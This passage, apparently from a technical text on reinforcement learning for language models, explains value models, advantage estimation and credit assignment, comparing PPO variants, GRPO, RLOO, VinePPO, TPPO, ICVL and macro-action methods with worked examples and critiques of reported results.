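Huang and colleagues start the value model as a copy of the reward model, then train it to predict the return at every token. Kazemnejad and colleagues explain that when there is no reward model to copy, the value model usually starts as the fine-tuned language model from before reinforcement learning, with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

The standard loss is the squared difference between prediction and observed return, averaged over the tokens of a response:

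$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the value model's weights. The mean is the constant that minimises squared error, so with unlimited data on a prefix, the value model would output exactly $V(s_t)$.

Some software also clips the value model's updates, much as PPO clips the policy's. If $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction from before the current batch, the loss for one token becomes

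$$\max\Big( \big(V_\phi - G_t\big)^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_\phi,\, V_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon',\, V_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon') - G_t\big)^2 \Big)$$

Suppose the old prediction was 0.5, the return is 1 and $\varepsilon'$ is 0.2. If the new prediction is 0.8, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.09. The maximum is then the second term, which no longer depends on the weights, so this token provides no gradient to raise the prediction further. If the new prediction falls to 0.2, the first term is larger (0.64 against 0.49), and its gradient still moves the prediction back towards the return.

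Huang et al. and Kazemnejad et al. both set $\varepsilon'$ to 0.2. That is a fifth of the range when rewards are 0 or 1, but preference scores can be much larger. A prediction that started at 0 and moved by 0.2 per batch would need more than 20 batches to reach a summary's score of 4.5.

### One outcome for a whole response

With a single final reward, no KL penalty and $\gamma = 1$, every prefix of a response has the same return, so the value model gets the same target at every token, even though the true values can differ widely. In the earlier example, 75% of continuations from "It is" named Paris, and 100% did once the policy had written " Paris". The target for "It is" is 1 when the response goes on to name Paris and 0 when it names Lyon, so the value model can learn 0.75 only from the mixture of outcomes after this prefix and similar ones. A KL penalty makes the targets vary from token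 to token, but the variation carries no information about which tokens were responsible for the score.

The loss is also insensitive to moderate mistakes. For one prefix, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi - G_t)^2\big] = (V_\phi - V)^2 + \text{Var}(G_t)$$

If the true value is 0.5, the variance of the outcome is 0.25, which is the lowest expected loss a value model can reach. A prediction that is wrong by 0.1 raises the expected loss only to 0.26. A value model can therefore come close to the lowest possible loss and still miss most of the changes in value from one prefix to the next.

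### Baseline and bootstrap

The effect of such mistakes depends on how PPO uses the predictions. As the " Lyon" example showed, an error in the baseline $V(s_t)$ adds variance but no bias, while an error in the prediction for a later prefix can add bias. Researchers call the later prediction a bootstrap target because it stands in for rewards that PPO hasn't counted yet.

According to *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), PPO uses the value model only as a baseline at one extreme of GAE, $\lambda = 1$, and relies on it completely at the other, $\lambda = 0$, except at the last token, where the real reward arrives.

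The value model's predictions mostly need to separate easy problems from hard ones when they serve as a baseline, but as bootstrap targets they have to separate good steps from bad ones within a response. If the predictions are 0.2 too high at every prefix of a hard problem, the error cancels at every token but the last when $\lambda = 0$, while at $\lambda = 1$ it makes all the advantages noisier. If the predictions are right on average for the problem but rise at a wrong step, the error does more harm at $\lambda = 0$.

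### Checking the predictions by sampling

Researchers can check a value model's prediction for a prefix against a Monte Carlo estimate, which is the average reward of many continuations sampled from that prefix. For rewards of 0 or 1, the estimate's standard error is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$, where $V$ is the true value and $K$ is the number of continuations. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 continuations, 0.044 with 128 and 0.031 with 256.

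Kazemnejad et al., Shan et al., Wang et al. and Manvi et al. ran such checks on math problems with automatically graded answers. Their results are only indirect evidence about value models that predict learned preference scores, because those scores take many values instead of two and the responses are often shorter.

Kazemnejad and colleagues did the earliest of this work in 2024. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO and took the average reward of 256 continuations from each step as its true value. The value model did well on a standard measure, explaining 70 to 90% of the variance in the true values. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, for most of training it gave the best one the highest value barely more often than the 20% expected by chance. If most of the variance is between easy and hard problems, that would explain both results, and this value model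 would be a useful baseline but a poor bootstrap target.

VinePPO uses this kind of sampling during training, in place of a value model:

1. The software splits each response into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
2. The policy writes nine new continuations from the start of each step, and their average reward becomes the value of that prefix.
3. The change in value across a step becomes the advantage of every token in it.

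PPO doesn't train the policy on the extra continuations. VinePPO's advantages have the same form as those at $\lambda = 0$, but their errors are sampling noise rather than bias.

VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90% of the time, while PPO's value model gradually improved to 65%. With nine continuations, no estimate can be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's high accuracy therefore suggests that most prefixes had true values close to 0 or 1, which agrees with the paper's finding that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

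The sampling lengthened each training step from 80 seconds to 380 for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 312 to 583 for the 7-billion one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one, even though Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned the settings for PPO. The comparison isolates the effect of the value estimates well because the two methods differed in nothing else. However, responses had at most 1,024 tokens. Sampling nine continuations from each reasoning step of a 20-step response generates about as much text as 90 extra responses, which takes a lot of computation when each response runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

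### Larger value models and written reasoning

A larger value model doesn't seem to solve the problem. Shan and colleagues froze the policy and trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. Errors were similar at every size but varied sharply between seeds.

Their explanation is that an ordinary value model must produce its number in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some value functions require more sequential computation than that, however wide the layers are. The scaling experiment is better evidence than the proof, which uses specially constructed problems and so doesn't establish that the value functions for mathematics homework require that much computation.

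Shan and colleagues therefore let the value model write out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Its error fell steadily with size. They also tested how often each value model ranked the best of several candidate continuations first:

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary value model | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
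| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The trained policy improved much less. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with written reasoning, 50.4% with a pretrained ordinary value model and 50.2% with GRPO. Each training iteration with written reasoning used about 2.1 times as much compute as one in standard PPO.

### Tracking-Value PPO

Wang and colleagues report the opposite pattern, a slightly better value model and a much better policy. In their October 2026 paper, they tested whether a value model predicts if value rises or falls along a response. At five points while training Qwen3-8B-Base, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 training problems and estimated the value at nine places in every response, using up to 128 continuations per place.

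The standard value model and the Monte Carlo estimates agreed on the direction of change 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Random guessing would give 50%. In one response, when the policy falsely claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution, the Monte Carlo estimate of the chance of success fell by 0.992, but the value model's prediction rose by 0.036.

Sampling noise pulls these percentages towards 50%, because the test counts every nonzero change between two estimates, however small. At the first checkpoint, only 60% of the changes exceeded one standard error, and about a third would have done so if they were all noise. Many of the counted changes were therefore probably noise, and even a perfect value model would agree with those only half the time. Noise can make the value model look less accurate than it is, but it doesn't readily explain a result below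 50%.

To improve the predictions, Wang and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. With a final reward $R$ of 0 or 1, each new token multiplies the odds of success:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} \cdot \frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t,\, R = 1)}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t,\, R = 0)}$$

Suppose the chance of success after "It" is 0.5, so the odds are 1. If " is" comes next in 60% of the continuations that succeed and 20% of those that fail, then adding " is" multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and raises the chance of success to 0.75. Multiplying the odds by 3 adds $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ to the log-odds.

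Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) builds this sum into the value model. At each prefix, the network outputs an increment $c_t$, and the prediction is

$$V_\phi(s_t) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i\right)$$

The training target is still the final outcome, but the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, instead of squared error. An increment affects every later prediction, so its gradient adds up all the later errors:

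$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c_i} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=i}^{T} \big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)$$

Bayes' rule holds for the true values, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned increments match the true ones, and the targets contain no more information than before.

With the policy held fixed, the new design raised agreement on direction by about two points over a standard value model with the same loss:

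| Value model | Loss | All changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard | cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| TPPO | cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

The 95% intervals for 50.70% and 52.71% overlap slightly. But in full training with eight responses per prompt, TPPO averaged 41.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model and 45.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model. These scores were 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than PPO's. A weak PPO baseline can't account for the gains, because GRPO scored only 35.4% and 38.5%.

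### Why the scores rose so much

The main runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the value model served only as a baseline. Better predictions of direction could therefore reduce noise but not bias. For a baseline, it matters more that the predicted values are close to the true ones. On responses to AIME problems, TPPO's predictions were closer than PPO's at every position tested.

The fixed-policy test also leaves out what happens when the policy and value model train together. At update 100, the two methods agreed with the direction of change about equally often. From update 200 to 500, TPPO led by 3.9 to 6.8 points. Over the same period, PPO's policy lost variety. The share of neighbouring places with different estimated values fell from 67.5% to 48.6% with PPO, but only from 69.4% to 67.6% with TPPO. A policy that always succeeds or always fails on a problem learns nothing more from sampling it.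 TPPO also had smaller gradients and lost randomness more slowly, which suggests that much of its gain comes from steadier updates that kept the policy exploring.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to better credit assignment. As evidence, they report that the sign of TPPO's advantages agreed with a Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's from update 200 on. This measure has a flaw, however. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, so any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage after a success and a negative one after a failure. The reference has the same sign unless all its continuations had the same outcome as the response. In that case the reference advantage is exactly 0, and the test counts a disagreement. A policy with more predictable outcomes therefore lowers the agreement, even if the value model is just as good. The figures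 in Wang and colleagues' appendix fit this explanation closely:

| Policy update | TPPO's lead in sign agreement | TPPO's lead in stretches where the estimated value changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

The loss function also explains part of the gain. Cross-entropy improved PPO even with a standard value model, though not as much as the full method did. TPPO with squared error got worse early in training, so adding up increments isn't enough to produce the gain. One further test would be to train with TPPO's average prediction for each response in place of its separate predictions for each token. If most of the gain remained, better credit within responses couldn't be the main cause.

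### Other responses as input

In a November 2026 paper, Manvi and colleagues introduce In-Context Value Learning (ICVL), which adds information to the value model's input rather than changing its output. ICVL places other responses to the same prompt, each with its reward, before the response being evaluated. The average of those rewards already estimates the prompt's value, and the responses show what a correct answer looks like and how the policy tends to go wrong. The policy never receives this information, so the trained model doesn't need it when people use it.

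The extra information $I$ must be independent of the next token, given the prefix. For a fixed prefix, the expected contribution of the baseline to the gradient is then still zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t, I)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t, I)\big]\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = 0$$

Other responses meet this condition because the policy samples them separately. The rest of the same response and its reward do not. If the value model receives the reward $R$ of the response it is evaluating, its best prediction is $R$ at every prefix. The advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is then $R - R = 0$, the changes in value at $\lambda = 0$ are also 0, and the policy learns nothing.

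Manvi and colleagues deliberately gave a value model the response and its reward. Its training loss reached 0, but on new data its predictions did not correlate with ICVL's. The correlation was 0.57 for a value model without extra information and 0.70 for one that received the correct answer.

ICVL itself was checked at nine places in each of 16 responses, with eight continuations per place. The table gives the squared error in each third of a response.

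| | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| ICVL | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, so the ordinary value model did worse than a constant prediction in the middle of a response. However, the sample is small, and a reference based on eight continuations is noisy.

Other studies disagree about where in a response predictions are worst. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value model's errors grew towards the end, and suggested that it had memorised early steps, which are more alike. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that prefixes of 1,024 tokens were harder to judge than longer ones. Given two prefixes from the same problem, one leading to success and one to failure, its value model gave the successful one the higher value 60% of the time at 1,024 tokens and 84% from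 4,096 tokens on. The results differ partly because the first study measured error and the second measured ranking. Early values may all lie close to the problem's average, which keeps errors small but makes the prefixes hard to rank.

To test the effect on training, Manvi and colleagues trained the value model once on stored responses from Qwen3-1.7B and then kept it fixed. They trained the policy with PPO on 1,024 responses. Scores are percentages.

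| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| PPO, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
| PPO with ICVL, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| PPO, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| PPO with ICVL, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

At $\lambda = 0$, training with an ordinary value model barely changed the policy's performance, while ICVL produced the best result on every benchmark. This is strong evidence that a low $\lambda$ is harmful because of errors in ordinary value models.

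ICVL may have little effect at $\lambda = 0.99$ because the advantages are noisy. Each advantage adds up changes in the value model's estimates over roughly the next 100 tokens, with later changes counting less. If those changes are uncorrelated and equally variable, the advantage's variance is about 50 times that of a single change. Manvi and colleagues instead say that PPO relies mostly on observed rewards at this setting. That can't fully explain the result for long responses, because the final reward still counts for less the further away it is, so early advantages depend mostly on the value model.

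ICVL also had an advantage in the comparison with GRPO, because its value model learned from a large stored collection with 32 graded responses per prompt, which GRPO didn't use. Imitating the correct responses in that collection raised the AIME score only to 13.0%, so the data alone don't account for the gain. Manvi and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on larger models, on rewards other than 0 and 1, or with a value model that keeps training alongside the policy.

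### Relying on predictions only where they are accurate

Wen and colleagues update the value model during training and decide for each problem whether to use its predictions as bootstrap targets. The policy samples 16 continuations from a prefix of an earlier response. If recent predictions for the problem have been accurate and the policy has solved it at least once, most continuations stop after 10,000 tokens, and the value model's prediction at that point replaces the final reward. Otherwise, all 16 run to the end and receive real scores. Each continuation's advantage is its real score or predicted value minus the average across all 16.

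In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on olympiad proofs graded by another language model, so the reward was neither a human preference score nor an exact check. The method's best score was 20.6%, compared with 18.5% for GRPO, and it passed GRPO's best score using 2.5 times less computation to generate text.

In a simplified version of the method, the score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% between steps 30 and 40 without the check on each problem, but reached 15.3% with it. At that point, only 18% of the sampled problems had passed the check. Even on those problems, the value model's prediction at the starting prefix was off by 0.21 on average, and the advantages had a correlation of only 0.39 with those from complete responses.

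The length of the continuations mattered too. When they were 2,000 tokens long instead of 10,000, the score peaked at 16.6% and then fell. This is probably because the chance of success usually changes less over a shorter stretch, so errors of the same size hide more of the change.

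## One action per token or one action per response

PPO uses a value model to give each token its own advantage. Because the value model's predictions are often poor, one alternative is to drop them and treat the whole response as one action. In this response-level formulation, the prompt $x$ is the only state. The policy chooses a response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and receives one reward $R(x, y)$, the score minus the KL penalty. The episode then ends.

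Treating the whole response as one action makes the task a contextual bandit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal is that the algorithm doesn't have to explore how the environment reacts to actions, since adding a token to a text always has the same result. The drawback is that feedback arrives only once per response, so shaped rewards can't be given partway through.

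Implementations often mix the two formulations. OpenAI described the InstructGPT environment as a bandit, but trained the model with a per-token KL penalty and a value function, as in token-level PPO.

### Where the two formulations agree

Suppose the policy has just generated a response, and the software computes one advantage $A = R(x, y) - b(x)$ for it, where the baseline $b$ depends only on the prompt. The response-level gradient estimate is

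$$A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token-level estimate when every token has the advantage $A$. The two sides are equal for each response, not just on average. Code for the response-level view therefore computes one advantage and copies it to all tokens, as Lambert describes.

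On fresh samples, the gradients of PPO's token ratios add up to the gradient of the ratio for the whole response. Before the first update every ratio is 1, so the gradient of each token's ratio is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. The response's ratio is the product of the token ratios, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. The token-level and response-level losses have the same gradient only if the token-level loss sums the token terms, because dividing by the response's length would change how much each response counts.

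In the running example, "It is Paris" had a total reward of 0.94 and the value model predicted 0.5 from the prompt. The response-level advantage is therefore 0.44 for all four tokens. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ gave them 0.44, 0.46, 0.35 and 0.10. The difference at any token is

$$\big[R - V(s_1)\big] - \big[G_t - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{k<t} r_k + V(s_t) - V(s_1)$$

For EOS this is −0.06 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.34. The right side depends only on the prefix, so it acts as a baseline and adds nothing to the gradient on average, but it does add noise because a token gets credit for progress the response made before it. Once a response has named Paris and an automatic check is certain to give it 1, exact prefix values would make every later advantage 0. With a response-level advantage, training still makes those later tokens more probable. This effect cancels only over many samples, when other continuations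 of the same prefix get the same credit.

*OPPO* (2026) describes the same relation from the other direction. If the only reward comes at the end, the changes in value along a response add up to $R - V(s_1)$, and GRPO behaves as if the value stayed at $V(s_1)$ until then.

Three features of token-level PPO can make a difference:

| Feature | Effect compared with one advantage per response |
|---|---|
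| Baseline that depends on the prefix | same gradient on average, with less noise if the predictions are good |
| Bootstrapping, with λ below 1 | biased gradient if predictions for later prefixes are wrong |
| Several updates on one batch | token ratios and response ratios diverge after the first update |

### Advantages from a group of responses

The simplest baseline for a whole response is a running average of all rewards during training. This average is the same for easy and hard prompts. RLOO and GRPO instead sample $k$ responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards.

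RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts the average reward of the other responses. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the average $\mu$ of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token of response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. For four responses with rewards 3, 1, 0 and 0:

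| Reward | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.33 | −0.82 |
| 0 | −1.33 | −0.82 |

RLOO's baseline doesn't bias the gradient, because the policy samples the other responses independently. GRPO's average includes the response's own reward, but this alone would only multiply the expected gradient by $(k-1)/k$.

Dividing by $\sigma$ has a larger effect. Scores of 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9 produce the same GRPO advantages as scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0, namely 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With a learned reward model, a gap of 0.1 may be mostly noise. With rewards of 0 and 1, the division gives more weight to rare outcomes. If 90% of a group is correct, each correct response gets an advantage of 0.33 and each wrong one gets −3. If 10% is correct, each correct response gets 3 and each wrong one gets −0.33.

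Tokens in a response can end up with different credit even when they all get the same advantage. Suppose RLOO compares "It is Paris", with reward 1, and "It is Lyon", with reward 0. The advantages are 1 and −1. Since "It" follows the same prompt in both responses, its two contributions to the gradient cancel, and so do those of " is". The remaining gradient makes " Paris" more probable and " Lyon" less probable.

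After that point the prefixes differ, so any cancellation depends on how the network generalises. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) reports that training raised the probability of a similar share of tokens in successful and failed responses, although the two kinds of response had advantages of opposite sign. It attributes this to updates on one token affecting others, mainly occurrences of the same token and tokens the model was unsure about. The effects on tokens that both kinds of response share then tend to cancel, which leaves more credit for tokens specific to the successful ones.

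### The case against modelling unfinished responses

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue that PPO is needlessly complicated for training on human preferences. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The reward model scores only full responses.
2. Each token leads to the next prefix with certainty, so the process reduces to a prompt and a finished response.
3. A pretrained policy concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so gradients are not very noisy to begin with, and reducing the noise further isn't worth the bias.
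4. Training therefore doesn't need to model partial responses.

The outcome of a response can be decided before the reward arrives, even though reward models usually score only full responses. Chess also gives a result only at the end, but a player can make the losing mistake on move ten. Ahmadian and colleagues add that the KL terms at earlier tokens aren't meaningful rewards. That may be true of each term alone, but together they form the KL penalty in the objective. Zhong and colleagues also improved PPO by spreading a learned preference reward over the tokens.

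Because transitions are deterministic, the same policy is best under both formulations, but some prefixes are still more promising than others. In the earlier example, the chance of success was 0.75 after "It is" and 1 after " Paris".

*ProbePO* (2026) provides evidence that such differences are useful in training. The method samples continuations from selected prefixes to estimate their values, then shifts credit within each response while keeping the average advantage of its tokens the same as in GRPO. Because the average is unchanged, any gain must come from how credit varies within a response. ProbePO beat GRPO with three models on six benchmarks, even at equal training time. The rewards came from automatic checks, so the gain may differ in size with preference scores.

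Ahmadian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the noise is low. First, PPO's reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$. Second, in a Llama model fine-tuned for dialogue, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens had over 90%. Third, PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, so removing it did no harm.

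However, small choices at each token add up over a response. If the top token had a probability of 0.6 at each of 50 steps, only about one response in 120 billion would consist entirely of top tokens. Token probabilities don't show whether different responses get different scores. The clipping rate was low partly because the researchers took only two gradient steps per batch, which kept training close to the fresh-sample case, where the choice of formulation matters least.

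### What the win rates show

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their argument with learned preference rewards on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, and HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the reference summaries or with the responses people had preferred in the original data. The TL;DR results below are for Pythia-6.9B, and the HH results are for Llama-7B.

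| Method | Action | Baseline | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | token | value model | 67.6% | 32.0% |
| Token-level policy gradient | token | value model | 70.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | response | running average | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two samples | response | the other response | 74.2% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four samples | response | the other three responses | 77.9% | 64.1% |
| DPO | – | – | 66.6% | 61.9% |

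The comparison between the token-level policy gradient and REINFORCE tests the formulation most directly. The token-level method is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without ratios or clipping, so it doesn't bootstrap. REINFORCE was ahead by 0.3 points on TL;DR and 3.0 on HH, which is roughly a tie, since the standard error of such a difference is about two points with 1,000 test prompts. The two methods have the same expected gradient, and the result suggests that the value model's predictions for prefixes were no more useful than a running average. This is evidence against this value model, but only indirect evidence against treating tokens as actions.

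RLOO's lead over REINFORCE can't come from the formulation either, because both treat the response as one action. With four samples, RLOO gained 7.2 points on TL;DR and 8.8 on HH by using a prompt-specific baseline and more responses per prompt. Both changes mainly reduce noise, so they should have helped very little if noise were as unimportant as the argument assumes. A leave-one-out baseline could also be combined with token-level actions and intermediate rewards, which Ahmadian and colleagues list among the things they didn't explore.

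PPO's 32.0% on HH is much harder to attribute to token-level actions, since the other token-level method scored 20 points higher. PPO's responses there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the token-level policy gradient, 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, and a 16-token reply will rarely win. The researchers also tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. This all suggests that PPO was a weak baseline in that experiment.

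In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues obtained much better results from PPO. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on each of five preference datasets and averaged its scores over six categories of benchmarks. PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. When trained on the HH data, the PPO model scored 57.9 and the DPO model 57.8, whereas PPO had trailed by 30 points in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiment on the same data. Compared with DPO, PPO's largest average gains were 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, and it lost 2.5 in truthfulness.

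The two studies used different models and tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable. For example, preference training hardly changes scores on benchmarks of factual knowledge. Still, Ivison and colleagues' results make it unlikely that PPO is inherently 30 points worse than DPO on this kind of data. They didn't test RLOO or REINFORCE, so RLOO's lead in the table hasn't been tested against well-tuned PPO.

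### Macro actions

An action can also be longer than a token and shorter than a response. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups consecutive tokens into macro actions, which by default have a fixed length of $n$ tokens. The policy still generates one token at a time, but the value model makes one prediction per macro action, each macro action gets one advantage, and its probability ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. With $n = 1$ the method is ordinary PPO, and with unlimited $n$ it treats the whole response as one action.

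The table gives the average score from a learned reward model on test prompts. WebGPT is a question-answering dataset.

| Task | PPO, 2B model | Macro actions, 2B | PPO, 7B model | Macro actions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.84 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| HH | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| WebGPT | −0.62 | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.56 |

Chai and colleagues express the gains as percentages, up to 68%, but these mean little because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Human judgments are better evidence. On TL;DR, judges preferred the summaries from macro actions in 74% of comparisons for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one. On HH the figures were 52% and 56%, which are too close to 50% to distinguish from a tie with 50 comparisons.

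In experiments by Chai and colleagues, the best $n$ depended on the task and on how the responses were evaluated. Every larger value they tried beat $n = 1$ on the reward model's score. By that measure, treating the whole response as one action worked best on TL;DR, and $n = 10$ worked best on HH. But GPT-4 rated the summaries higher with $n = 5$ than with shorter or longer macro actions.

Part of the gain may come from GAE. If both methods use $\lambda = 0.95$, the final score of a 50-token summary has a weight of 0.08 in the first token's advantage under ordinary PPO. With macro actions of five tokens, the summary has ten steps and the weight rises to 0.63. Raising $\lambda$ in ordinary PPO would have a similar effect, so a comparison with PPO at $\lambda = 1$ would help separate the benefit of longer actions from that of a longer horizon.

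The method also helped in programming, where the reward came from a compiler instead of a preference model. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 9.5% of problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 7.0% when trained with PPO.

### Blocks that change only the ratio

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, argue that a decision such as defining a variable usually spans several tokens. Their method, Multi-token Policy Gradient Optimization (MPO), keeps an advantage at every token but replaces its probability ratio with a weighted geometric mean of $K$ ratios:

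$$\tilde{\rho}_t = \exp\left( \sum_{n=1}^{K} w_n \log \rho_{t+n-1} \right), \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{K} w_n = 1$$

MPO uses this instead of a plain product because products of ratios vary too much and trigger too much clipping. It also needs extra network modules that predict several tokens ahead, which are trained before reinforcement learning begins.

Despite its blocks, MPO is still mostly token-level PPO with a slightly smoothed ratio. In the best setting from a parameter search, the second token had a weight of 0.06 and each later weight was 20% smaller than the one before. With $K = 5$, this leaves 82% of the weight on the first token.

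With automatically checked rewards, MPO raised PPO's score on the HumanEval programming benchmark from 39.0% to 40.3% with 1 billion parameters, from 59.8% to 64.0% with 1.5 billion and from 80.5% to 84.1% with 7 billion. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gains amount to two, seven and six more problems solved. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy was 77.1% with $K = 2$, 75.3% with $K = 3$ and 78.9% with $K = 5$. Accuracy fell and then rose as $K$ increased, which suggests that differences of a few points are partly noise.

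### A value model that sees only the prompt

Sequence-Level PPO combines ideas from both formulations. It uses a value model, as PPO does, but only to predict the policy's chance of success from the prompt. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every token the same advantage, $R - V(x)$, and keeps PPO's ratios and clipping for individual tokens. This prediction replaces GRPO's group average, so the method needs only one response per prompt.

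They trained on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| RLOO | 46.2% | 57.0% |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| Sequence-Level PPO | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Sequence-Level PPO leads GRPO by one point or less, and its main benefit is speed. It matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, a value model of 1.5 billion parameters gave the highest average, 58.6%, and reduced memory use by 12.8%. The smaller value model was evidently enough because judging a problem's difficulty is easier than judging a half-finished solution.

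PPO also used $\lambda = 1$, so on fresh samples the two methods have the same expected gradient, and bootstrapping can't explain PPO's lower scores. The loss function doesn't explain them either, since PPO remained unstable when the researchers trained its value model with the same cross-entropy loss. Noise from poor prefix predictions is a plausible cause.

Wang and colleagues blame what they call the tail effect. PPO's value model distinguished correct from incorrect solutions only near the end, and the advantages for correct solutions then shrank towards zero. But advantages should shrink once the outcome is clear. The late separation is a fault only if the earlier text contained the decisive step, and we can't tell whether it did from the plots of predicted values without an independent estimate of the true values.

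The Tracking-Value PPO study, by a different Wang and colleagues team, found that standard value models fail to track how value changes over the course of a response.

### Combining turns and tokens

For an agent that acts over several turns, there is a natural unit between the token and the whole episode. In each turn the agent writes a response, and the environment carries it out and returns an observation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate one advantage for each turn and one for each token, then combine them:

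$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha \left( A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \bar{A}_k^{\text{tok}} \right)$$

Here $k$ is the turn, $j$ is the token and $\bar{A}_k^{\text{tok}}$ is the average token advantage in that turn. The bracketed term averages to zero over the turn, so the turn's advantage sets the average credit, and the token advantages only change how credit is distributed among the tokens.

The token advantages in these experiments used $\lambda = 1$ and no discount, and rewards came only at the ends of turns. All tokens of a turn therefore have the same return, which cancels when the software subtracts the average. The bracket becomes the turn's average predicted value minus the predicted value at that token.

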